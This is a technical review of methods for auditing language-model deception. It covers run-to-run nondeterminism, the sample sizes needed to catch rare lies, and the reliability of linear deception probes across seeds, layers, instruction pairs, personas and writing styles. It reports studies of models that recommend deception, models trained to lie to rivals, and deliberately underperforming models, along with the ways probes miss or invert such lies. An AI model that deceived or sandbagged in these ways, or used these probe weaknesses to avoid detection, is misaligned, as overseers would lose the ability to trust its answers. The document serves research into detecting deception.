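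Repeated runs can differ even under greedy decoding (temperature zero), which should make them identical. Rounding is one reason. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two different orders gives two different results. In a language model, the order depends on the hardware and on the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the response may then change too.

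In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In one example, the token "know" was more likely than "have" on one run (49.75% to 43.91%), but "have" was slightly more likely on another (46.65% to 46.64%). One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. For models that don't write long reasoning, it was under two points on the same test. The variation almost disappeared with FP32, a 32-bit number format.

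An auditor who uses a commercial service usually can't control any of this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes an argument by He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch of requests, but that the batch depends on what other customers send at the same moment. This variation matters mainly when the next token is uncertain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several types of chip and found that hardware effects were negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

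Yuan and colleagues recommend either several sampled runs with error bars or a single temperature-zero run in FP32. Several sampled runs are better for a deception audit, because a single temperature-zero run can miss a less common false answer.

### Are deceptive answers less stable than honest ones?

*Think Before You Lie*, a study led by Google DeepMind researchers, argues that deception is inherently fragile. It uses dilemmas in which being honest means losing more and more. In one, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model chooses between an honest option and a deceptive one, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning. The researchers tested six open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families, as well as Gemini 3 Flash.

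The study measures whether a model recommends deception. People decided which option counted as deceptive, and the paper acknowledges that a recommendation may not match what the model would do under stress. A different result on a repeated run means that the model's advice changed, and a model that recommends deception may still believe its own statements.

When they had to answer immediately, the models favoured honesty about 80% of the time, and less often as the cost rose. Reasoning made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally helped more. The researchers then disturbed the answers in three ways:

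- They reworded the dilemma, changing words, punctuation and sometimes the order of the options.
- They resampled the reasoning and compared the first answer with four later ones.
- They added random noise to the model's activations at every step of the reasoning, at 2% of the size of a token's embedding (the numbers that represent it).

Rewording and noise, like resampling, clearly made deceptive answers flip much more often than honest ones. The paper plots the flip rates but doesn't list the numbers.

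The researchers propose that deception is metastable, a term from physics for a state that lasts only until something disturbs it. They think deceptive answers occupy smaller regions of the model's activation space than honest ones, so a small disturbance is more likely to move the model out of them. On this account, reasoning makes models more honest partly because each new sentence is another small disturbance.

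The resampling result could arise without this explanation. Suppose a model answers a prompt deceptively with probability $p$, independently on each run. A deceptive answer followed by an honest one has probability $p(1-p)$, and so does the reverse, so switches in the two directions are equally common. But the flip rate divides each count by the number of first answers of that type, so it is $1-p$ for deceptive answers and $p$ for honest ones. If 20% of answers are deceptive, 80% of the deceptive answers will flip, compared with 20% of the honest ones.

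The ratio is the same when $p$ varies between prompts. If $p_i$ is the rate for prompt $i$, the two flip rates are

$$F_{\text{deceptive}}=\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i p_i} \qquad F_{\text{honest}}=\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}.$$

The two flip rates have the same numerator, so their ratio depends only on the overall share of deceptive answers. Suppose the model always deceives on 10% of prompts, deceives half the time on another 20%, and never deceives on the rest. Its answers are still deceptive 20% of the time overall. On a rerun, 25% of deceptive answers and 6.25% of honest ones flip, which is again a ratio of four to one. The size of the flip rates reflects how consistently the model answers each prompt, but the ratio would be the same for any kind of answer given 20% of the time, deceptive or not.

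*Think Before You Lie* does not control for this in its resampling comparison. Since reasoning made the models more than 80% honest in many cases, ratios well above four would be unsurprising. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, use the same calculation as a baseline in studying whether models change their answers when users push back. They find that when a model starts from its minority answer, a flip mostly reflects a return to its usual answer.

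The paraphrase result has the same problem if the original wording is the same kind of wording as the paraphrases. Some of those flips may also come from the order of the options, because the models tended to favour the last one.

Counting switches in both directions would be a better test of metastability. If a disturbance pushes models out of deception, switches to honesty should outnumber switches to deception, so the overall share of deceptive answers should fall. Resampling alone can't produce such a fall, except by chance, because both samples come from the same distribution.

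The noise result doesn't follow from the arithmetic in the same way, since noise alters the model and the switches don't have to balance. But adding noise at every step of the reasoning also produces a different chain of thought, so it could act much like drawing another sample. When the researchers added noise only once, just before an immediate answer, they found no difference between honest and deceptive answers except for one model on one dataset. They suggest that noise has to accumulate before it has an effect. That may be right, but this version of the experiment is the cleanest, and it gives metastability little support.

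The researchers also asked the model for an answer after each sentence of its reasoning. Stretches of honest answers were longer than stretches of deceptive ones, in a sample with equal numbers of final switches to honesty and to deception. Balancing the sample removes part of the base-rate problem, but honest and deceptive stretches alternate, so longer honest stretches mostly mean that the model favoured honesty after more of the sentences.

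Interpolation gives the best evidence for the geometric account. The researchers took two reasoning traces that led to the same answer, recorded the last-layer activations just before each answer, and moved in small steps from one set of activations to the other. At each step they checked whether the model still gave that answer with probability above 0.5. They used equal numbers of honest and deceptive pairs, so the result doesn't depend on how common each answer is.

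| Model | Honest pairs: paths that stayed above 0.5 | Deceptive pairs: paths that stayed above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 83.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 100% | 49.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 100% | 100% |

Two models show a substantial difference and two show none. Adding noise produced a gap of about four points in Qwen 3 4B, which could easily be chance with 192 pairs of each type. The interpolated states are also artificial, and a model may never reach them in an ordinary run. Deception may well occupy narrower regions in some models, but these results don't establish that an auditor will find deceptive answers less repeatable than equally rare honest ones.

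The paper also reports that the reasoning is a poor guide to a deceptive decision. Gemini 3 Flash read reasoning traces from Gemma 3 27B, cut off before the decision, and correctly predicted about 97% of the honest recommendations but only 53% of the deceptive ones. The paper describes the second figure as chance level. But Gemini predicted deception for only about 3% of the honest traces, so its predictions of deception were usually right. The reasoning often contained signs of deception, but Gemini recognised none in nearly half of the deceptive runs.

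### Consistent and inconsistent failures

A deceptive answer that disappears on the next run could be a random slip, or it could come from a stable tendency to deceive occasionally. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, study a broader version of this question for AI errors in general. They divide a model's error into bias, the part that persists from run to run, and variance, the part that changes. Error-incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

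$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}.$$

For a model that lies with probability $p$ on one prompt, the squared-error version of this formula gives a squared bias of $p^2$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$, which add up to $p$. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by this sum, or $1-p$, which is also the flip rate of deceptive answers under resampling. Any rare lie therefore scores as highly incoherent, so the measure can't distinguish an accident from a deliberate policy of lying rarely.

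The measure is more useful for comparing conditions with similar error rates. Hägele and colleagues drew at least 30 samples per question in most of their experiments, which covered science questions, coding and safety tests. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions also lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers compared the shorter and longer halves of the samples for each question. The longer half was more incoherent even though accuracy was nearly the same, so rarer errors can't explain the difference. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but not on the hardest.

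These experiments mostly concern mistakes rather than lies, and the commercial models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, date from 2025. If deception follows the same pattern, verdicts will vary more between runs on long agent tasks than on short questions, so auditors will need more repeats of the most expensive tests.

### How many runs does it take to see a rare lie?

If a model lies with probability $p$ on each run, the chance of seeing at least one lie in $n$ independent runs is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs

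$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

| Lies per run | Chance that three runs show none | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 14 |
| 6% | 83% | 49 |
| 1% | 97% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 2,995 |

*The Instability of Safety* recommends at least three samples per prompt, because a verdict from three samples agreed with its reference classification 95% of the time. Three samples may be enough to find out what a model usually does, but they are far too few to rule out a rare lie. If a model is honest in all three runs, it could still lie up to 63% of the time, at 95% confidence. Huang and Zhang, who took 21 samples per item, calculate that even 21 honest runs are compatible with a rate of up to 13%.

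The table assumes a perfect detector. If the detector catches only half of all lies, and the model lies in 1% of runs, it takes 598 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one correct flag. If the detector also has a 1% false positive rate, 299 runs of the same model will produce about three lies and three false alarms, so a flag only justifies reading the transcript.

The auditor also has to decide whether to repeat one prompt or try many. A 1% deception rate could mean that the model lies in about one of every hundred runs of each prompt, or that it always lies on one prompt in a hundred. In the second case, 299 runs of a prompt that the model answers honestly would find no lies, while one run each of 299 randomly chosen prompts would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

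Direct testing becomes impractical for behaviour that appears once in 100,000 uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a smaller test. It estimates the probability that each test query will elicit the behaviour, then looks at how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. The growth is regular enough to forecast the highest probabilities among 100,000 queries from a test of 1,000. But the forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test queries, so an auditor still needs prompts that resemble the model's actual use.

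## How much does a probe's verdict depend on how the probe was built?

A finished probe always gives the same score to the same saved activations. Two probe verdicts on one response can therefore differ only if the activations changed or the probe was built differently.

Retraining a linear probe with a different random seed usually makes little difference, but retraining it with a different pair of instructions can turn a probe that ranks worse than chance into a fairly good one.

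### Training the same probe again

The usual deception probe is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Training minimises

$$\sum_i \ln\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot a_i+b)}\right)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $a_i$ is the list of activations for example $i$, $y_i$ is $+1$ for deceptive examples and $-1$ for honest ones, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This function has a single lowest point, so every starting point leads to the same probe if training runs for long enough. A seed can still matter if it also decides which examples the probe trains on.

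Refitting a probe with a different random seed can have very little effect on its score. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) refitted linear probes with six to ten seeds, mostly on models of the board game Othello. Each seed changed both the starting weights and the examples held out for testing, but the probes' score moved by at most 0.0007.

The training loss of more complex probes, such as small neural networks, has no single lowest point, so the seed matters more. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks, using 100 seeds for each design. Choosing the seed that did best on validation data, instead of a middling one, typically lowered the weighted error rate on test data by 0.3 percentage points. Replacing the simplest linear design with the best one lowered it from 6.4%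 to 2.5%. Still, the best seed on the test data was often much better than the one picked using validation data, so validation was a limited guide to performance on unfamiliar text.

Seeds also matter more when the test differs from the training data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) retrained probes that predict whether a model's answer is unreliable, using five seeds. Scores were on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. When the test came from a different kind of task, one probe's score had a standard deviation of 0.10 on a single dataset, but its average score over three datasets had a standard deviation of 0.05. A benchmark average can therefore look stable while the results on each dataset vary across seeds.

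New training examples can change a probe more than a new seed can. Jayabahu used the game in which a model should tell a secret bit truthfully to allies and falsely to rivals, and trained a probe to recognise whether the prompt contained an honest or a deceptive instruction. Three runs with 300, 1,000 and 2,000 rounds of the game gave AUROCs of 0.965, 0.849 and 0.897. The 95% interval for the first run was 0.948 to 0.978, which excludes both later results. That interval came from resampling the test rounds while keeping the probe fixed. Error bars calculated this way leave out the variation from refitting, so they can't show how much a rebuilt probe would differ.

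In another part of the same work, a truth probe on an instructed Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.205, 0.479 and 0.531 with three seeds. Anyone who ran only the first seed would have reported a clear inversion, but the other two results are close to chance.

Larger training sets may reduce this variation, but it isn't clear how large they need to be. The standard deception probe is trained on about 300 pairs. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes for false statements kept getting better at detecting sabotage by AI agents as the training set grew to 153,000 rows, with no sign of levelling off.

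### Which choice matters most?

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, simultaneously varying the instruction pair, the set of factual statements, the layer (20, 25 or 31) and the pooling rule. The pooling rules averaged over the first five or ten tokens of the response, all but the last five or ten, or only the chat template tokens. They measured each probe's AUROC on 150 responses from three deception datasets and calculated how much of the variance each choice explained. They then repeated the sweep on Llama 3.3 70B.

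| Choice | Share of variance, Gemma 2 9B | Share of variance, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Pooling rule | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% | 18.4% |

Variance is a squared quantity, so these percentages exaggerate the contrast in AUROC. On Gemma, AUROC typically differed about a fifth as much between layers as between instruction pairs, and about a tenth as much between pooling rules.

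The shares also depend on the range of options in the sweep. Natarajan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 57 instruction pairs. Sixteen covered types of deception (such as white lies, concealment and forgery), 34 were general phrasings of honesty and dishonesty, and seven were controls such as joking and role-play. If the sweep included the controls, part of the 70.6% reflects only that a probe built to detect joking is poor at detecting deception. The three layers were much more alike than the instruction pairs, since they all lie between about halfway and three-quarters of the way through the network. A sweep over every layer would probably have given the choice of layer a larger share.

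Still, it makes sense that the instruction pair matters. The statement is the same under both instructions, so a probe can learn only the difference the instructions make. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect a type of deceptive intent, and that a different instruction produces a detector for a different type.

In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, the prompt made the model a spokesperson for Boeing and asked whether the company had known about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained with an instruction to state the opposite of the truth scored it as honest. They suggest that the standard probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

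An auditor could improve a probe's AUROC by choosing a better instruction pair. Over ten datasets, the standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement, chosen on separate validation data, reached 0.721, a gain of 0.032. Choosing the best of the 16 deception types separately for each dataset gave 0.797, a gain of 0.108. The gain varied between datasets. On one, the standard probe already scored 0.984 and the best alternative added 0.001. On the part of MASK where the standard probe scored 0.374, a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

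The gain of 0.108 is too optimistic as a forecast because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset using the same data they used to measure the gain. To test how well these choices held up, they randomly split each dataset in half ten times. The best probe on one half was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. The match between probe and dataset is therefore real, but more often than not, a different probe was best on the other half.

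An auditor who knows the type of deception in advance can choose a probe before seeing the results. In synthetic tests where the researchers knew the type, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases. It ranked among the top three in only eight, which suggests that the probes share much of their signal. But an auditor usually doesn't know which type a model will use. A verdict from one of these probes is also hard to interpret without knowing the instruction pair used to build it.

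### Why the pooling rule can still reverse a result

The pooling rule can matter despite its 0.6% share. In September 2026, one researcher found a case on Llama 3.2 3B where it determined whether an edit to the responses helped or harmed a probe.

The researcher trained two probes on 287 role-playing responses. One probe averaged the activations over the whole response, and the other averaged them over only the last four tokens. Both probes scored 912 responses to multiple-choice tests, including some responses from a model that was deliberately underperforming. The researcher then replaced each response with a fixed sentence that gave the same answer without any reasoning, and scored these sentences without changing the probes.

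| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original responses | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The difference between the two changes was 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448.

This result is compatible with the 0.6%. The share that Natarajan and colleagues report is a main effect, which in a balanced design is

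$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{variance of the average AUROC for each option}}{\text{total variance of AUROC}}.$$

If an option raises AUROC in some settings and lowers it in others, the changes cancel out in the average. The fixed sentence, for example, changed AUROC by less than 0.01 when averaged over both pooling rules. An analysis of variance on the table's four AUROCs would attribute 0.1% of the variance to the sentence, 38% to the pooling rule, and 62% to the combination of the two. In a large sweep that reports only main effects, the effect of such a combination would be counted as unexplained variance, which was 23.6% on Gemma.

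The tests also differ. Natarajan and colleagues averaged over many probes and three datasets, while the experiment on Llama 3.2 3B moved a single type of probe from free-flowing dialogue to structured test answers. The last four tokens of such an answer differ greatly from the response as a whole, so the pooling rule could affect the verdict more.

The experiment doesn't show how often this happens, because it used only one small model and one replacement sentence. Removing the reasoning also removed the text on which the labels depended, and both probes ranked worse than chance on the fixed sentence. Each pooling rule had its own probe, so the weights changed along with the tokens. The researcher did not retrain the probes to see how much the results would vary, and the interval covers only variation between responses. In an earlier test on Gemma 2 9B, the sentence had almost no effect under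 whole-response pooling.

Kramár and colleagues' results on cyberattack requests are stronger evidence that pooling can change verdicts. They compared two linear probes that they trained in the same way. One used the plain average of the token scores $s_j$. The other used the highest value of a running average,

$$m_j=\tfrac{1}{2}s_j+\tfrac{1}{2}m_{j-1}, \qquad \text{score}=\max_j m_j.$$

| Error | Plain average | Highest running average |
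|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed in long prompts | 99.13% | 1.73% |
| False alarms on long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 13.55% |
| False alarms on harmless security conversations | 8.20% | 75.41% |

The long harmless prompts contained over 900,000 tokens on average. In a prompt of that length, a short harmful request has almost no effect on a plain average. It does move a running average, but so does any harmless passage that briefly looks suspicious. Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold on short prompts, so neither threshold was adjusted for long ones. A lie in one sentence of a long agent transcript presents much the same problem, although these probes were not built to detect deception.

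### When the training labels leave the meaning open

A probe can make no errors in validation and still measure something other than what its builder intended. In Jayabahu's game, the true bit $t$ and the prescribed answer $p$ match in every conversation with an ally. If the builder trains only on allies, a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe therefore get the same data and labels, and end up with the same weights. More validation on allies can't show which of the two the builder has. With a rival, $p=1-t$, so the same scores satisfy

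$$\mathrm{AUROC}_p = 1-\mathrm{AUROC}_t.$$

A score of 0.080 for detecting the truth is also a score of 0.920 for detecting the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this complete overlap between labels perfect aliasing. An auditor therefore can't conclude from the 0.080 alone that the model has learned to hide the truth from the probe.

The main experiment used a Gemma 2 9B model rewarded in training for lying to rivals and being honest with allies. After training, it lied to rivals on every test trial. The model answered with one of two letters whose meanings changed randomly from trial to trial, so a probe could not find the true bit by learning which letter was coming. Across three separately trained copies of the model, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 at the final layer. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000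 on the same activations.

Mixed training helps because the true bit and the prescribed answer disagree on about half of the examples. A probe that tracks the prescribed answer therefore gets the rival examples wrong in training. A linear probe can't fix this by combining the prescribed answer with the speaker's role, because the true bit equals the prescribed answer for one role and its opposite for the other, and no weighted sum of role and answer can represent that.

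The choice of layer mattered a great deal here. In one copy of the model, the ally-only probe's AUROC was 0.354 at layer 26, 0.008 at layer 27, and zero from layer 29 on. In every inverted case the paper plots, Jayabahu's probes ranked the trials correctly at earlier layers. The 2.7% that Natarajan and colleagues found for the layer is an average for a different kind of probe, and does not rule out a sudden reversal like this.

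Some of the remedy's gain may come from extra data, because mixed training used about twice as many examples and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The remedy also requires labelled lies, which an auditor may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. All the main results come from one game with one-token answers.

The most serious limit is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the prompt instead of anything like a belief. Jayabahu tested a harder version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas it could read a stated bit perfectly by layer 4. That delay is evidence against simple copying. But in this version the model answered only about 73% of ally questions correctly and lied to rivals about 55% of the time,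 so it lied less reliably than in the main experiment.

### Does the same problem affect standard deception probes?

The standard probe learns to tell an honest instruction from a deceptive one, so its label is "the prompt told the model to lie", which may differ from "the model lied". Suppose a model lies at rate $d_h$ under the honest instruction and $d_d$ under the deceptive one, and the two instructions are equally common. On trials where the deceptive instruction requires a lie, Jayabahu shows that the two labels agree at a rate of

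$$\gamma=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-d_h)+d_d\right].$$

If the model always obeys the instruction, $\gamma=1$ and the training labels can't be used to tell the instruction apart from the lie. Gemma 2 9B reached this value with Jayabahu's default instruction. With a weak hint, it almost never lied, and $\gamma$ was 0.519. A value near 0.5 means that knowing the instruction barely helps predict whether the model lied.

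This formula applies to answers that the model writes itself. The standard recipe inserts the same true statement under both instructions, so the training data contain no lies. Such a probe detects lying only if the activations that follow an instruction to deceive resemble those of a model that is actually deceiving someone.

In the game, instruction probes did not consistently separate lies from truthful answers. Jayabahu trained each probe on four wordings and tested it on a fifth, checking whether its scores distinguished trials where the model obeyed and lied from trials where it disobeyed and told the truth. Only two of the five held-out wordings gave enough of both kinds of trial. At the final layer, the AUROC was 0.607 for one and 0.080 for the other. These results show that a probe can detect a deceptive instruction without reliably ranking lies above truthful answers. They don't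 isolate the effect of refitting, because both the training and the test wordings differed between the two cases.

*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists negation, the probability of the text, deception-related scenarios and writing style among the other accidental features that earlier probes learned from their training data. Such a probe inverts if the feature accompanies lies in training but honest answers in the test. Von Klinski and colleagues compared eight published linear probes and also stress that the make-up of the training data affects how well a probe separates lying from other concepts.

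### Frozen or refitted probes for a new version of a model

When a developer updates a model, an auditor who keeps the old probe can measure both versions with the same instrument, but the probe may no longer fit the updated model. Training a new probe solves that problem, but a difference in scores may then come from the probe rather than the model.

Refitting a probe can give misleading results even when the model's weights stay the same. On one of Jayabahu's 14 prompt variants, the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080, while the frozen probe had 0.986. The prompts' different lying rates don't explain the gap, since two variants with rates of 80.3% and 80.5% had refitted AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080. Among 12 pairs of variants with similar lying rates, the median difference in AUROC was 0.335 with refitted probes. It was 0.025 with the frozen probe, which could score only ten of the pairs.

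Frozen probes can also fail when the task changes. Jayabahu applied a mixed probe from the game with a stated bit to the version where the model had to work out the bit, and the probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282 on a reward-trained Gemma model. A probe refitted on the new task reached 1.000, although on a different subset of trials.

A crossed test measures the effect of the model and the effect of the probe separately. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play 30 characters, such as Charles Darwin, using 300 question-and-answer examples for each. They trained truth probes on the original model and on each of the 30 fine-tuned models. They then scored 14,400 statements with all four pairings of model (original or fine-tuned) and probe (trained on the original or a fine-tuned model). A higher score means the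 probe rates a statement as more likely to be true.

| Average score | Original probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.891 | −1.317 |
| Fine-tuned model | −1.242 | −1.606 |

An auditor who refitted the probe for each version would compare −0.891 with −1.606 and report a fall of 0.715. On average across the table's rows and columns, changing the model accounts for 0.320 of this fall and changing the probe accounts for 0.395, so more than half of the apparent change in the model would come from the probe.

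The old and new probes pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 between their weights (1 means identical directions and about 0 means unrelated ones). On the Darwin model, their scores ranked the statements almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. The probes therefore differed mainly by a general shift in scores, and resetting each probe's threshold on statements of known truth should correct for most of it.

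Heavier training also changed the probe's direction. Sturgeon and colleagues used Open Character Training, which teaches a model a character's voice and worldview in several stages. At layer 56, the cosine similarity between the old, frozen probe and the new, refitted one was 0.40, compared with 0.82 after lighter fine-tuning. The researchers also measured how far the training had moved the character's false beliefs towards the model's representation of truth, relative to other false statements. On a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1, the refitted probe gave a shift of 0.201 and the frozen probe 0.04.

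Refitting had changed both the probe's direction and the scale of its scores. To separate the two effects, Sturgeon and colleagues kept the old direction but reset the 0 and 1 points on the new model. The shift was then 0.39, so the frozen probe's low reading came mostly from its outdated scale.

The bias can also go the other way. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on bad medical advice, which made it express harmful views on unrelated subjects. For statements denying historical atrocities, the shift towards truth was 0.29 with the refitted probe and 0.48 with the frozen one. For Qwen 3 8B, the figures were 0.16 and 0.52. An auditor therefore can't treat either kind of probe as the cautious choice.

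The two kinds of probe are most informative together:

- If the frozen probe fails on a new version but a refitted one works, the information is still there and the old detector needs replacing.
- If the frozen probe works but the refitted one fails, the training data for the new probe are the first thing to check, because they may leave its meaning open.
- If both work but their average scores differ, the threshold probably needs resetting.
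- If both fail, the new version may represent the truth differently, but two badly built probes would give the same result.

These checks need some test items on which the truth and the prescribed answer differ, because a probe can classify every honest example correctly and still give inverted verdicts on lies. The checks take little extra compute, since running each model version once over the test items produces activations that both probes can score.

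## Do probe verdicts survive rewording, new styles and new settings?

A harmless change to a test should not change the probe's verdict. Suppose one user asks for Australia's capital, another asks which city is the capital of Australia, and the model lies to both by answering Sydney. A probe that flags only one of those answers is unstable. But changing the input can also change what is true, what the model treats as true, or what it says, and then a different verdict may be correct.

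Researchers have studied whether probe verdicts hold up by keeping a probe fixed and changing its input, from swapping a few words to testing a completely different kind of deception. Small changes are the easiest to interpret because the right verdict is clear. With a new persona, it can be hard to tell whether the probe failed or the model changed.

### Rewording the question

The most dramatic result on rewording comes from *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026). Zolfaghari trained two versions of each of five small open models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones, then trained probes to tell the two versions' activations apart. On questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.9997. Zolfaghari then reworded 106 questions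 in three ways: substituting words, restructuring sentences, and translating the questions into another language and back. On the reworded questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59.

Three seeds for Gemma 2 2B all gave scores between 0.549 and 0.571, so the fall wasn't a fluke of one training run. If each question supplied one honest and one dishonest example, a score would need to be about 0.58 to differ clearly from chance, and only Llama 3.1 8B reached that.

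Zolfaghari concludes that the probes depend on the surface wording of the questions, but this is hard to reconcile with other results in the same study. The TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on exam questions in subjects such as physics and philosophy. A probe tied to the wording of its training questions should have done worse on these than on paraphrases. Swapping a few words also lowered scores about as much as translating the whole question twice.

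A mismatch between models could explain both results. Zolfaghari fine-tuned each version by adding a small set of weights, called an adapter, and later lost the original computing environment, so the paraphrase test may have used adapters with different settings. When Zolfaghari trained two adapters on random data unrelated to honesty, a probe could still tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. The original probes may therefore have detected particular adapters and failed on their replacements. Running the original questions through the adapters from the paraphrase test would settle this. Even then, the evidence on deception would be indirect, because these probes distinguish between two models rather than separating one model's lies from its truths.

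Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, changed the form of the statements instead. They trained probes on simple statements and their negations to predict whether the model was about to answer "True" or "False", then tested them on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on less tidy factual claims. On Llama 3.1 8B the probes still worked, although the best layer moved from about 14 to 16. On Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary logistic probe became erratic from layer to layer, while a probe designed to handle negation was stable from layer 21. Predicting an answer is easier than detecting a lie, but the Gemma result shows that sentence form alone can make a standard probe erratic.

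### Changing the style

Kumar tested a bigger change on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Kumar trained the probes on factual questions that the model answered twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to answer falsely. The probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.998 in the ordinary style. Kumar then had the model answer again with an added instruction to use one of eight styles: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal, slang, robotic, poetic or sarcastic.

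Averaged over the styles, AUROC fell to 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for 4B, 0.609 for 12B and 0.485 for 27B. Kumar attributes this to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the cues the probe had learned.

For the 4B and 27B models, Kumar also trained probes on a mixture of ordinary answers and four of the styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic), and tested them on the other four. These are the averages for the four styles that the mixed training left out:

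| Probe | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, first experiment | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Ordinary training, second experiment | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Mixed training, second experiment | 0.979 | 0.983 |

In the second experiment, mixed training closed about three quarters of the remaining gap to a perfect score. Both probes used the same layer and method, and neither had seen the test styles, so the gain must come from the training data. The activations contained a usable signal, but ordinary training had combined it with features of one writing style.

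Training data can't account for the rest of the recovery, because the 27B model's ordinary probe had already risen from 0.485 to 0.921 before Kumar added any styled examples. Kumar attributes this rise to using layer 34 instead of layer 27. The new layer would then account for 0.436 of the gain and the new data for 0.062. The 4B model's ordinary probe also improved between the experiments, from 0.542 to 0.993 on the robotic style, and Kumar gives no reason for it. The supposed fragility of larger models disappeared at the same time. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the fragility, but an unlucky choice of layer fits these numbers better.

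An auditor could easily make the same unlucky choice. Every layer in the last 70% of the network scored above 0.996 in the ordinary style, so validation data in that style can't show which layers are robust, though examples in several styles might.

Sarcasm accounted for most of the errors that remained after mixed training. The probe scored 0.937 on sarcastic answers from the 4B model and 0.932 on those from the 27B model, compared with at least 0.988 on the other three test styles. Sarcasm, unlike slang, can make an honest answer literally false, so the lower scores may not reflect a flaw in the probe.

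Kumar's probes also seem to detect the instruction to lie more than the lie itself. When told to answer falsely, the model gave the correct answer 29–41% of the time. The probes distinguished these failed lies from honest answers just as well as they distinguished successful lies from honest answers, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both. Every style test kept the honest or dishonest instruction in the prompt, so a probe that recognised only the instruction could pass them all.

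A high AUROC within each style doesn't guarantee stable verdicts, because a style such as pirate speak could raise every score and push honest responses over a threshold set on ordinary text.

### Giving the model a persona

A persona prompt changes more than the manner of speaking, because a character may hold different beliefs. The standard probe separated a plain assistant's true answers from a persona's false ones only while each answer kept its own prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues ran the same comparison on other published probes, using 15 characters that included a medieval physician and a citizen of Star Trek's Federation. They also tried putting both answers under the assistant's prompt. The AUROCs below are for Llama 3.3 70B:

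| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Both under persona | Both under assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements after honest or dishonest instructions (the standard probe) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 |
| Factual statements, plus questions where the prompt demands a wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.978 |

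The last column, for the shared assistant prompt, is a control. Under both that prompt and the shared persona, half the answers are text that the model would not have written there. Most of the probes still did well under the assistant prompt, so this mismatch probably doesn't explain why probes fail under a shared persona.

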